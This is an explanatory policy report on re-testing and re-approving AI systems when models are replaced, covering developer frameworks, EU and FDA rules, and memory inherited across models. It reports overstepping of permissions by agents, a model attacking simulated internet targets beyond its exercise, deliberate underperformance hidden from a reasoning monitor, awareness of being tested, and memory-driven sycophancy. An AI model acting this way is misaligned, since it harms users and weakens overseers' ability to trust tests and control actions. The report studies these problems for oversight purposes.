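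OpenAI has not restored the persuasion category. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) both list the framework's tracked categories as biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so a new model's persuasiveness alone no longer triggers the framework. The old category would probably not have caught the GPT-4o update, released the same month OpenAI dropped the category, because flattering people is different from changing their opinions through argument.

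In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, covering models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations. The threshold is severe, large-scale harm, so an everyday assistant that makes its users slightly too trusting would fall well below it.

OpenAI tests for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on or attachment to the assistant. In October 2025, it created test conversations to check whether a model's answers broke OpenAI's policies on the subject. The newer version described in the Astra card uses simulated users who adapt to the model's replies over a long conversation. The score is the share of the assistant's messages that comply with the policy. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison model.

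That comparison is useful, but each test is a single conversation with a simulated stranger. A real user may have confided in earlier models for two years, and the new model will receive notes from those conversations. A more realistic test would give the old and new models the same stored notes from consenting users and have both answer the same requests for advice. Graders would count how often each model flattered the user, encouraged dependence or discouraged a second opinion. OpenAI could refuse to release a model that did clearly worse than the one it was replacing.

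OpenAI's tests of *dots*, always-on agents that it launched in September 2026, come closer to measuring what happens to permissions over time. In one test, an agent powered by Astra handled a series of tasks in the same workspace, and its permissions often changed between tasks without the user saying so. Graders flagged moderate overstepping in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. Examples included carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. There were no severe breaches. In a different test, the agent responded correctly in all 17 cases where someone explicitly changed its permissions partway through a task.

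If overstepping becomes more common as a workspace fills up, a model that inherits years of notes and connected accounts may be riskier than the same model in a fresh account. The test doesn't establish this, because one model did all the tasks. A developer could adapt the test by having the old model do the first tasks and the new model do the last ones.

### Reporting a result and blocking a release

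A published score doesn't show that a bad score would have stopped the release. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored better on emotional reliance than GPT-5.1, which was already in use. It gave no pass mark with the comparison, so readers can't tell whether GPT-5.1 failed or how strict the release test is.

| What OpenAI tests | Can a bad result stop the model? |
|---|---|
| Weapons, cybersecurity and self-improvement abilities | Yes, if leadership finds the safeguards insufficient |
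| Alignment of Astra models before staff use them widely | Yes, for use inside the company |
| Deception, reliability and personality | Yes, under the promise of May 2025 |
| Emotional reliance | The cards report scores without a pass mark |
| Persuasion | Not a tracked category since April 2025 |

The second row is a change from 2025, when the review OpenAI described came before public deployment. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company required Astra models to go through a period of restricted use and pass alignment tests before employees could use them broadly as coding agents.

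Outside testers had less power over the release. The UK AI Security Institute, which could only advise, put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises whose instructions did not mention internet access. In 60 of 499 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and attacked targets on the simulated internet. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI published these results and released the model. The results may well have been compatible with a safe release, since the institute noted that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation.

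Re-testing before release is also less reliable when a model suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that, because Astra showed this awareness so often and the testing time was so short, a low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way.

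OpenAI also instructed Astra to do badly on purpose in tests of ability and to hide it. On one set of questions about dangerous knowledge, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would cheat of its own accord. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did, so a gate could end up relying on misleading test results.

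### Duties imposed from outside

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses this risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, though the Act is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

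A developer that follows the code assesses a model before putting it on the market and explains to the EU's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must revise that explanation if something materially undermines it, such as further training or new tools that change what the model can do. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. The developer runs the tests itself, and the AI Office doesn't approve each release.

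The code also names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. It defines this as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. It mentions conversations over many turns as a particular concern. OpenAI therefore has to consider manipulation for Europe, even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion. The definition might not cover an assistant that gradually made its users more dependent without any strategy to do so.

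Abraham and Bucknall point out that the code doesn't clearly define a "material" change. A developer that thinks a change is too subtle to announce, as OpenAI did in April 2025, could also conclude that no new assessment is necessary.

Companies that modify someone else's model rarely take on these duties. Under European Commission guidelines, a company generally becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25 operations. An integrator that adjusts a model's tone for its customers would normally use a tiny fraction of this, and one that switches from one finished model to another has not modified a model.

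In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. An auditor could check whether a company had kept a promise such as OpenAI's to block launches over bad behaviour. However, an auditor working between releases would discover a skipped test only after users had been moved to the new model.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed a White House accord in September 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company could leave when a failed test became expensive.

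### What testing costs, and what delay costs

Developers publish little about their testing budgets, but their prices give a rough idea of the computing cost. Suppose a developer tests emotional reliance with 1,000 simulated conversations. In each, the user sends 20 messages of 100 tokens and the model writes 20 replies of 300 tokens, processing the whole conversation again for each one. GPT-6.1 Terra costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens.

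| | Tokens | Cost with Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Input, including rereading | 78 million | $78 |
| Replies | 6 million | $30 |
| Total | 84 million | $108 |

Terra costs a tenth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra, so running the same test on Astra, the flagship, would cost about $1,080. The full cost would be higher because a second model has to play the user, a third has to grade the answers, and hidden reasoning adds more tokens. Even if these raised the cost tenfold, to about $10,800, a large developer would hardly notice it, so cost is a poor reason to leave influence out of pre-release testing.

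Expert time costs more. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the company worked with over 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model. It doesn't give their hours or pay. If each had worked ten hours at $150 an hour, the total would have been about $255,000. Monitoring after release is a further expense. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the computing cost of monitoring Astra's tool use as significant but gives no figure.

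Re-testing also delays releases, which is a drawback for the developer and its users. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October and GPT-6.2 Astra arrived on 17 November, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new flagship. The wait probably did most of them little harm, since they still had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than three months old.

Delay sometimes keeps a worse model in use. The October 2025 update reduced poor responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%, so every extra week of testing would have left those people with the weaker version. GPT-6 Astra was also safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's simulated workplaces, even with the usual instructions about when to ask for permission. Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 8% of tasks, and Astra in 3%. Keeping Sol for 1,000 such tasks would mean 50 more bad outcomes. OpenAI designed the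 tasks to be difficult, so the gap in ordinary work is probably smaller.

But a developer can't know that a new model is better until it has tested it. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o looked like an improvement, even to the users who tried it, but it was sycophantic. A developer can also repair the old model while it tests the new one, much as OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy within hours by changing the system prompt. So the delay objection supports a short re-test for a narrow repair with a clear benefit, such as better answers to people in distress. It is a weaker argument for rushing a new flagship model into accounts where the old one already works tolerably well.

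## Re-approving products and public services when their model is replaced

A developer's tests can't cover every job that customers will give a new model. A model that passes them may still misread one hospital's abbreviations or word a warning so mildly that nurses ignore it. The company that built the model into its product has to find such problems. Its earlier test results offer limited help because they describe the product with the old model.

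Long before chatbots existed, regulators of medical devices and machinery required manufacturers to seek approval again after a big enough change. Under a similar rule for AI products, a changed product would have to be re-evaluated before release. Unlike the developer's own tests, this would sometimes require an outsider's agreement. The regulators were concerned with safety, accuracy and security, so applying their rules to inherited influence is an inference.

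Suppose a company sells hospitals a ward assistant that reads patients' notes and vital signs, warns nurses when somebody is getting worse, and answers questions about patients. It runs on a general-purpose model from an AI developer. After two years, the nurses rarely double-check it, and it has permanent access to the records. The developer announces that it will retire the model, and the company wants to move the assistant to the successor. Assume both the European Union and the United States regulate the assistant as a medical device.

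### When a changed system counts as new in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems. These include AI for listed uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI in products that already need an outside body's approval, as many medical devices do. A provider must complete a *conformity assessment* before selling such a system. This is a documented check against requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. *Article 43* of the Act requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification", even if the system stays with the customer that already uses it.

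A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) examines how this definition would work in practice. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. Both companies supported or contributed to its series and would benefit from a narrow definition.

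In one of Schnurr's examples, which closely resembles the ward assistant, the vendor of a hiring tool replaces its general-purpose model, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. Schnurr doesn't classify the change, because the answer depends on what the first assessment anticipated. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's preamble, lists a new operating system or software architecture among the changes that may affect compliance. Replacing the model that writes every warning seems at least as serious, so an unplanned switch would probably take the ward assistant out of use for review.

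Because the assistant is a medical device, an outside body would then have to approve it. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider does the assessment itself. The provider of a hiring tool could therefore follow the Act and still hand the tool's role to a new model automatically.

The second assessment need not repeat everything. Schnurr cites the EU's Blue Guide, a handbook on product rules, which lets a manufacturer skip tests on anything the modification didn't affect. This rule makes sense for a machine with a new safety guard, but it is harder to apply to a language model. The same weights produce the warnings, the summaries and the answers to nurses' questions, so the company can't know which of these have stayed the same until it tests them.

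### Changes planned in advance

A company can avoid a new assessment by describing future changes in the first one. Article 43(4) exempts systems that continue to learn after sale, if the provider determined the changes beforehand. Recital 128 describes such systems as adapting automatically, which doesn't fit replacing one finished model with another. The ward assistant's maker would have to rely on the general definition of a substantial modification, which excludes any change the maker foresaw or planned in the first assessment.

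Much then depends on how specific the plan has to be. The company might promise to adopt a successor only if it detects at least as many deteriorating patients as the old model on a fixed set of cases. An assessor can judge that promise. A statement that the company will "update the model from time to time" would cover every future model and give the assessor nothing to judge. Schnurr points out that providers choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment, because this determines who has to reassess what later.

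The European Commission planned to issue guidelines on substantial modification in 2026, according to a statement reposted in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Schnurr recommends that they list changes that do and don't count as substantial. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address the earlier question of whether a system is high-risk.

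Even a well-planned change to one system can cause trouble in another. Schnurr describes a hospital with several AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before an operation. System C monitors patients afterwards and uses A's estimate to set its alarm limits, which are tighter for high-risk patients and looser for the rest to spare nurses false alarms. System A's maker then recalibrates it on data from newer patients, under a plan declared in advance, which makes it more accurate for elderly people.

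Suppose C uses its tight limits for anyone whose estimated risk is above 20%. The new version of A might estimate a patient's risk at 17% where the old version estimated 22%. The new estimate may be more accurate, but C's makers chose its limits using the old version's estimates, so C now sounds the alarm later for this patient. C has not changed, and the change to A was planned, so neither system would clearly need a new assessment. C relies on A's name and output format much as a nurse relies on a familiar assistant, and in both cases the new version inherits the old one's influence.

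A/B tests on real users create another gap. The Act allows tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions before approval, but only with a testing plan, registration, official oversight and the participants' informed consent. Few rules discussed so far require anyone to ask users before giving them a new model. However, Schnurr finds it unclear whether an A/B test inside a service already on sale counts as development or as deployment of a modified system.

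### Assistants that nobody assessed in the first place

The same hospital might give all its staff an ordinary chat assistant for letters and summaries. Its provider has not sold it as a medical device or for any other high-risk use, so it has never had a conformity assessment. If nurses start asking it about symptoms, it may influence patients' care as much as the ward assistant does. But when its model changes, there is no earlier assessment to compare the new version with.

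Schnurr illustrates this problem with a company that gives a general assistant to its whole workforce. Staff in the personnel department use it to summarise job applications, and some have it compare candidates. The Act makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if it changes a system's intended purpose to a high-risk one, but nobody at this company has decided to do that. Schnurr warns that a low threshold for what counts as such a change would turn many ordinary users of AI into regulated providers. That objection is fair, but with a high threshold, general assistants can gain influence over important decisions without ever needing approval.

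### The postponement and its side effect

The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet, so they would not stop the ward assistant's model from being replaced today. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. But Europe's medical-device rules already apply, and officials have published examples and a flowchart to help manufacturers decide which software changes are significant.

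Systems already on sale when the duties begin get further relief, because they can stay outside the new rules unless their makers substantially modify them (HumanXAI, 2026). This exemption spares companies from reassessing every old product at once, but it may also discourage upgrades. If the ward assistant is on sale before August 2028, its maker can keep the old model and avoid the duties, or replace the model and risk having to meet all of them. A cautious company might keep a worse model for years, or until the supplier switches it off.

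### How the FDA approves changes before they happen

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a manufacturer to submit a new application before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Many devices go through a review called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already authorised. Without a special arrangement, the ward assistant's new model would probably have to wait for such a review.

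In December 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with their application and later make the changes in the plan without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance on plans for AI devices. Healthcare Dive reports that the agency has authorised plans through all three of its main approval routes.

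The FDA recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes each intended change, preferably only a few specific ones. The second, the modification protocol, covers the data, any retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. The third weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. The guidance is advice, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, its device can become illegal to sell, and the FDA can seek to have it seized.

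One of the FDA's invented examples, which resembles the ward assistant, is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms, provided its *sensitivity*, the share of real emergencies it detects, stays within a fixed margin of the original's.

Suppose the original detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is 3 points, so the manufacturer must show that the new version detects at least 87%. The new version detects 89% in a test, but if the test included few emergencies, it could have scored that well by luck. The usual 95% confidence interval is the measured share plus or minus 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) / n), where n is the number of emergencies in the test.

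| Emergencies in the test | Measured sensitivity | 95% range | Clearly at least 87%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 89% | 85.9% to 92.1% | No |
| 1,600 | 89% | 87.5% to 90.5% | Yes |

In the FDA's example, the manufacturer compares each new version with the original device, not just the previous version. This prevents the gradual drift that weakened the disclosure thresholds discussed earlier, but only in what the test measures.

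Later in the example, after another round of retraining, the software can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this and change the device's official description. Because the plan didn't include prediction, the manufacturer needs a new application. But a new general-purpose model may bring abilities that the ward assistant's maker never advertises, and nurses may find them and rely on them anyway.

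The FDA's advice on telling users goes further than most AI disclosure laws. The agency recommends a label explaining that the device has a change plan and that updates may alter its performance. It also asks manufacturers how users will see which version produced a result, whether they can opt out of an update, and when the company would return to an earlier version. It asks, too, whether the company will rerun past patients' data on the new model and tell patients if the results differ in a way that matters. Manufacturers have to consider these questions, but nurses and patients don't automatically get a right to any of these things.

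### Whether a new foundation model could fit in a plan

A *foundation model* is a large general-purpose model on which other companies build products. The FDA's questions to manufacturers include a model's architecture among the parts that a plan might change, so size alone does not rule out a big technical change. The device must keep the same intended use, and the ward assistant would meet that condition.

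The larger difficulty is that the company has to describe a model that may not exist yet. The FDA wants manufacturers to propose specific changes that they can test and to explain how the training data represent the patients who will use the device. The maker of the ward assistant didn't train the foundation model, so it probably can't explain this. The FDA also asks manufacturers to keep test cases away from the people developing the model. An integrator that tests through a supplier's API sends its cases to the supplier, so it would need a contract that forbids the supplier to train on them.

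The most plausible plan would cover a move to one named, existing snapshot for a narrow task such as detecting deterioration. The company could test both snapshots on the same secret cases and switch only if the new one passed. A plan to adopt whatever the supplier releases next is much less likely to satisfy the FDA's request for specific changes. Nurses' open-ended conversations with the assistant about patients would be even harder to cover, because there is no short list of correct answers to test against.

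### Government buyers and banks

Large customers can use contracts to set their own conditions on model changes, even for products that no safety regulator reviews. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies in memorandum M-25-22 to seek contract terms requiring vendors to give notice before adding new AI features or components to systems the agencies have bought. Notice gives an agency time to test the new model or object to it.

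FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services, has a procedure for significant changes to a service. The procedure focuses on security, such as where data go and who can access them. If a supplier ran the ward assistant's new model on the same authorised servers as the old one, the change might raise few security questions even if the new model gave nurses quite different advice.

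Banks have had a similar check for longer. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to validate the models they use, including those they buy from vendors, and to check them again after material changes. The regulators had statistical models in mind, such as credit-scoring formulas. A bank can test a new formula by seeing whether it would have predicted the defaults on last year's loans, but it has no comparable record of the right answers for conversations in which an assistant advises customers about debt.

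### The Pentagon's 30-day target

These rules slow the adoption of new models, but the US military has decided to speed it up. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, issued a strategy for military AI. The memorandum (Department of War, 2026) directs the department's digital and AI office to arrange with vendors to have the latest models in use within 30 days of public release. This is to be "a primary procurement criterion" for models. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the same target.

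Deployment used to be much slower. According to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its cloud for top-secret government work. Hegseth argued that the department could not keep using models that were months or years old. If new models are more reliable, an 18-month delay exposes soldiers and clerks to avoidable mistakes.

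The 30-day target doesn't forbid testing, and the department could ask vendors for access before release and have its tests ready. But Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and he set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't say whether he meant the alignment of AI models or agreement among officials, but either way a tester who asked for more time would be in a weak position.

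In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, Courtney discusses the 30-day requirement alongside binding provisions in the 2026 defence authorisation act. The board can't waive those provisions because Congress enacted them. For the same reason, it couldn't exempt the ward assistant's maker from medical-device law if a military hospital bought the assistant.

General assistants have less protection. The strategy aims to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models through a platform called GenAI.mil. It also funds AI projects mainly according to their measured usage and mission impact. An agreeable assistant can score well on usage without being right, just as it can on user ratings. Combined with the 30-day target, these policies could very quickly pass a large amount of habitual trust to each new model.

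| Product | What the new model meets | Who outside the provider has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Ward assistant in the EU from August 2028, change not planned | Probably a new conformity assessment | An outside assessment body |
| Ward assistant in the EU from August 2028, change planned in detail | The tests in the plan | The assessment body, in advance |
| Ward assistant in the US, no change plan | Probably a new application | The FDA |
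| Ward assistant in the US, change covered by a plan | The tests in the plan | The FDA, in advance |
| General chat assistant in the same hospital | No product-safety review | Nobody, unless the hospital's contract provides for it |
| General assistant for US military staff | A target of 30 days from release | The department, as the customer |

### What re-approval costs an integrator

In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would add €3,000 to €7,500. If a company replaced its model three times a year and needed verification each time, it would pay €9,000 to €22,500 a year for verification, or roughly 5% to 13% of the system's value. The estimate predates products built on chat models, and an outside review of a medical device may well cost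 more.

The FDA charged a standard fee of $26,067 for a 510(k) application in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, with a lower fee for small businesses. Replacing a model three times in a year, with a new application each time, would have cost $78,201 in standard fees. A change plan avoids the later fees because the agency reviews it with the original application. Some modifications still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

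Time may be the harder problem. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer. Anthropic gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model, so a company that applied on the first day of notice could lose the old model at least a month before it had permission to use the new one. Amazon Bedrock gives six months' notice for most models, so a company that pinned its model there would have about three months to prepare the application. The ward assistant's maker would be wise to get a contract that keeps the old model running until the regulator decides.

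The AI Act gives European integrators some help with such contracts. Suppliers of components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with its provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. However, Schnurr finds that the Act contains little on how companies should tell each other about modifications. His companion paper, summarised in *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act*, suggests that the EU's AI Office publish voluntary model contract terms.

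The integrator also has to test the product, and showing that an error is rare means checking many answers. Suppose the ward assistant's maker wants to show that fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake. If testers check n answers and find no such mistake, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, so they need about 3,000 answers with no dangerous mistakes. If they find one, they need about 4,700 answers in total.

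A doctor who spent two minutes on each of the 3,000 answers would need 100 hours. At $150 an hour, the review would cost $15,000, several times the lowest European estimate for verification. The FDA also asks manufacturers which high-risk groups of patients they need to evaluate separately. Testing five groups to the same standard would take 500 hours and cost $75,000. A large vendor can spread that cost over hundreds of hospitals, but a hospital that built its own assistant would pay all of it.

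### Gates that are too strict or too loose

If re-approval costs an integrator $100,000 and takes several months for every new model, the integrator will skip most of them. The nurses keep the assistant they know, along with its known mistakes, until the supplier retires the model. The integrator then has to test the replacement against a deadline, when it is most tempted to do so carelessly. Schnurr similarly argues that a very broad definition of substantial modification would discourage companies from improving their systems. He would exclude routine updates from the definition.

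A loose re-approval rule fails less visibly. If a company can declare in advance that it will replace its model whenever the supplier does, the first approval covers models that nobody has seen. As a backstop, Schnurr suggests periodically checking whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification. He acknowledges that this would add work. The check would also come late for users, who would already have received every update in the series.

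The FDA's approach is a better starting point, because it sets the limits before the change and, in its example, measures every version against the original. Replacing the whole underlying model is also easy to recognise, so regulators don't need a vague threshold to detect it. A sensible rule might let a company approve the replacement itself if the new model passed tests that a regulator had already accepted. It might require an outside review if the model failed a test or the company gave the product new tasks. The main risk is that the accepted tests leave out something important.

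### Testing how much staff rely on the new model

Such tests may leave out how far people will follow the new model. A ward assistant can be as accurate as its predecessor but more dangerous if it justifies its mistakes so fluently that nurses stop questioning them. Sensitivity and false-alarm rates don't measure this because they cover only what the software reports, not how nurses respond.

Regulators have left some room for such a test. The AI Act's rules on human oversight mention *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The FDA asks manufacturers whether testing on stored data is enough to reveal a changed device's risks, or whether people need to use the device. Both provisions concern safe use in general, and a company could satisfy them without comparing how much people rely on the old and new models.

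The ward assistant's maker could run that comparison in a simulation. It would show nurses invented patients, with advice from either the old or the new model, and plant a few serious errors in the advice. Half the nurses would be long-standing users of the assistant and half would be new to it. If long-standing users missed more of the new model's errors than newcomers did, their habit of trusting the old assistant would probably have carried over. With 40 nurses working two hours each at $60 an hour, the nurses' time would cost $4,800, about a third of the cost of the doctor's time for checking 3,000 answers.

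## Limiting what an assistant remembers across model changes

A new model that has passed every test can still inherit two years of notes about each of its users. Limits on *persistent memory*, the information an assistant keeps about its users between conversations, reduce how much of this the new model receives. It still inherits the user's trust, the connected accounts and its place as the default assistant. People who propose such limits mostly want to protect privacy, and researchers who study memory mostly want assistants to remember accurately or flatter less, so applying their work to inherited influence is an inference.

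### How memory outlives the model

Memory works in four steps. A model writes down something from a conversation. The provider stores it in a database or a file. When the user returns, the software retrieves the entries that look relevant and adds them before the new message. A model then reads the entries along with the message, and it may be a different model from the one that wrote them.

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who insists that throwing belongings away is never right and asks for a keep-everything method called "Sentimental Archiving". The assistant records in its profile of the user that they prefer this method. In a fresh chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client and doesn't mention the method. The assistant tells the client to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving. It could not see the first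 conversation, so the idea came only from the note in the profile. If the provider had replaced the model between the two chats, the note would still have been there.

Developers store memory in four common formats. A *full transcript* keeps every word, and the model has to process all of it each time. With *retrieved chunks*, software cuts the transcript into passages and retrieves the few that best match the question. With *notes*, a model summarises the history in ordinary sentences and decides what to leave out. *Fixed-schema records* work like a form. The model fills in values such as "project A, deadline, Friday", and anything without a field is lost.

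The memory format affects whose view of the user the new model receives. Transcripts and chunks contain what the user and the old model wrote. A note such as "gets anxious about money and needs reassurance" is the old model's judgement, but the new model may treat it as fact.

### How much a new model can recall

In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) tested how well each format survives a change of model. They wrote 48 artificial histories and 160 questions about each, covering plain facts, facts that changed over time and contradictions. The answers were random codes, so a model could not guess them or know them from training. They tested two openly available models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which each have fewer than 10 billion parameters and are far smaller than the models behind commercial assistants.

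Each model built its own notes and its own fixed-schema records, and each then answered questions from both its own memory and the other's. The share of performance that survives the change is:

retained performance = (accuracy with the old model's memory − chance) / (accuracy with the new model's own memory − chance)

The codes were random, so guessing would almost never give a correct answer. Qwen answered an average of 47.19% of questions correctly from its own notes and 33.91% from Llama's, so it kept about 72% of its performance (33.91 / 47.19) when it inherited Llama's notes. Llama did better with inherited notes, averaging 47.53% from Qwen's and 37.62% from its own, a ratio of about 1.26.

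| Format | Accuracy, Llama and Qwen | Change when the other model wrote the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 71% and 91% | None, because no model writes it |
| Retrieved chunks | 53% and 56% | None, because no model writes them |
| Notes | 38% and 47% | +9.91 points for Llama, −13.28 for Qwen |
| Fixed-schema records | 85% and 99% | −0.11 points for Llama, +0.02 for Qwen |

Notes transferred poorly from Llama to Qwen because Llama wrote worse notes. In an early check, Llama's notes kept 64.5% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, compared with 85.6% for Qwen's. Goyal and Ray traced about 80% of the errors made when using notes to the writing stage. Rewriting the notes in the new model's style didn't help because it didn't restore the missing facts.

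The fixed-schema records transferred almost perfectly, but the researchers had designed the schema around the events they later asked about. A schema for everyday use would have no field for much of what people tell an assistant.

Before collecting the main results, Goyal and Ray recorded four predictions, each of an effect larger than five points. The two about search and repair held up. They also predicted that notes would lose performance after a change of model, and would lose more than fixed records. Both of these predictions failed because a large gain in one direction cancelled a large loss in the other.

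The finding about search matters for assistants that retrieve stored passages. A separate search model converts each passage into a list of numbers and looks for passages whose numbers resemble the question's. When the developer replaces the search model, the old numbers no longer match the new model's. Converting every passage again raised accuracy from 42.6% to 54.5%, but converting half raised it only to 47.5%. The half-converted system gave no error message, so a user would have noticed only that the assistant seemed forgetful.

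The researchers tested whether the new model could repair inherited notes to reach 90% of the accuracy of notes made for it from scratch. Working only from the old notes, it never succeeded in 48 attempts in either direction. With the original history available, Qwen succeeded in 34 of 48 cases. Llama succeeded in none because it reached its output limit before finishing.

These results measure recall, not influence. A model can remember a user's deadlines correctly without affecting their opinions, and the user may still trust a model more than any other adviser after it has lost half the facts about them. Poor recall with unchanged trust is arguably the worst outcome for the user, who has no reason to think that the familiar assistant now remembers them less accurately. The study also covers only one pair of small models and uses scripted histories, so its exact percentages are weak evidence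 of what would happen in a ChatGPT upgrade.

### When the memory is in the weights

Some assistants could store what they learn in a form that no user can read. For example, a phone can train an *adapter* to copy its owner's habits. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that the phone loads on top of the main model, and it normally fits only the model it was trained on. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to carry an adapter over to the next model.

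The main test used records of the tags 19 people had given to films, chosen from a set of 15. The phone first runs the old model, with the person's adapter, on a set of film descriptions and records the probability it assigns to each tag. It might give one film a 60% chance of "dark comedy" and a 30% chance of "violence". The phone then unloads the old model and trains a new adapter until the new model gives similar probabilities. This training doesn't require the tags the person originally chose.

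The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with the old personal model.

| What the phone had kept | Qwen, 2 billion | Qwen, 4 billion | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the old model didn't teach the new one | −15.4 | −12.1 | −13.7 |
| No history, but the old model taught with public examples | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.9 |
| Film descriptions without the person's tags | +1.9 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
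| Descriptions and tags, used to retrain | +2.4 | +2.3 | +0.1 |

The second row is the important one for policy. Even after the person's entire history was deleted, the old model passed on 86% to 97% of the accuracy that the phone would otherwise have lost. When Chen and colleagues used a teacher without the personal adapter on the stored descriptions, accuracy was 10.6 to 15 points below the old personal model's, so the preferences came from that model and not from the examples. The new adapter also tended to copy the old model's mistakes.

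A law that required companies to delete chat logs before an upgrade would not stop this kind of transfer. It would also have to cover anything the company had derived from the logs, including adapters. The method is a research system, though, and film tags are harmless.

### Whether memory makes assistants agree too much

In 2025 OpenAI had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. Researchers have since found this effect in several experiments, though it varies widely between models and kinds of question.

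*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations between 38 students at American colleges and a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini. Over two weeks, the students asked it their ordinary questions, about 90 each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without information about a student, and had another model judge whether each answer was too agreeable. A short memory profile of the student raised excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference to Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1.

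The study unintentionally resembles a handover between models. The profiles came from conversations with an OpenAI model, yet they changed the advice that Gemini and Claude gave. A successor that inherits a profile would also be using one drawn from another model's conversations.

Users are often right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted agreement as a fault only when a model went along with a claim it should have corrected or qualified. The Meta researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users, written to invite agreement. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Earlier conversation from a *different* invented user also raised it, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. Part of the effect seems to come from having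 any personal conversation in the model's context, so deleting a few sensitive facts from a profile would not remove that part.

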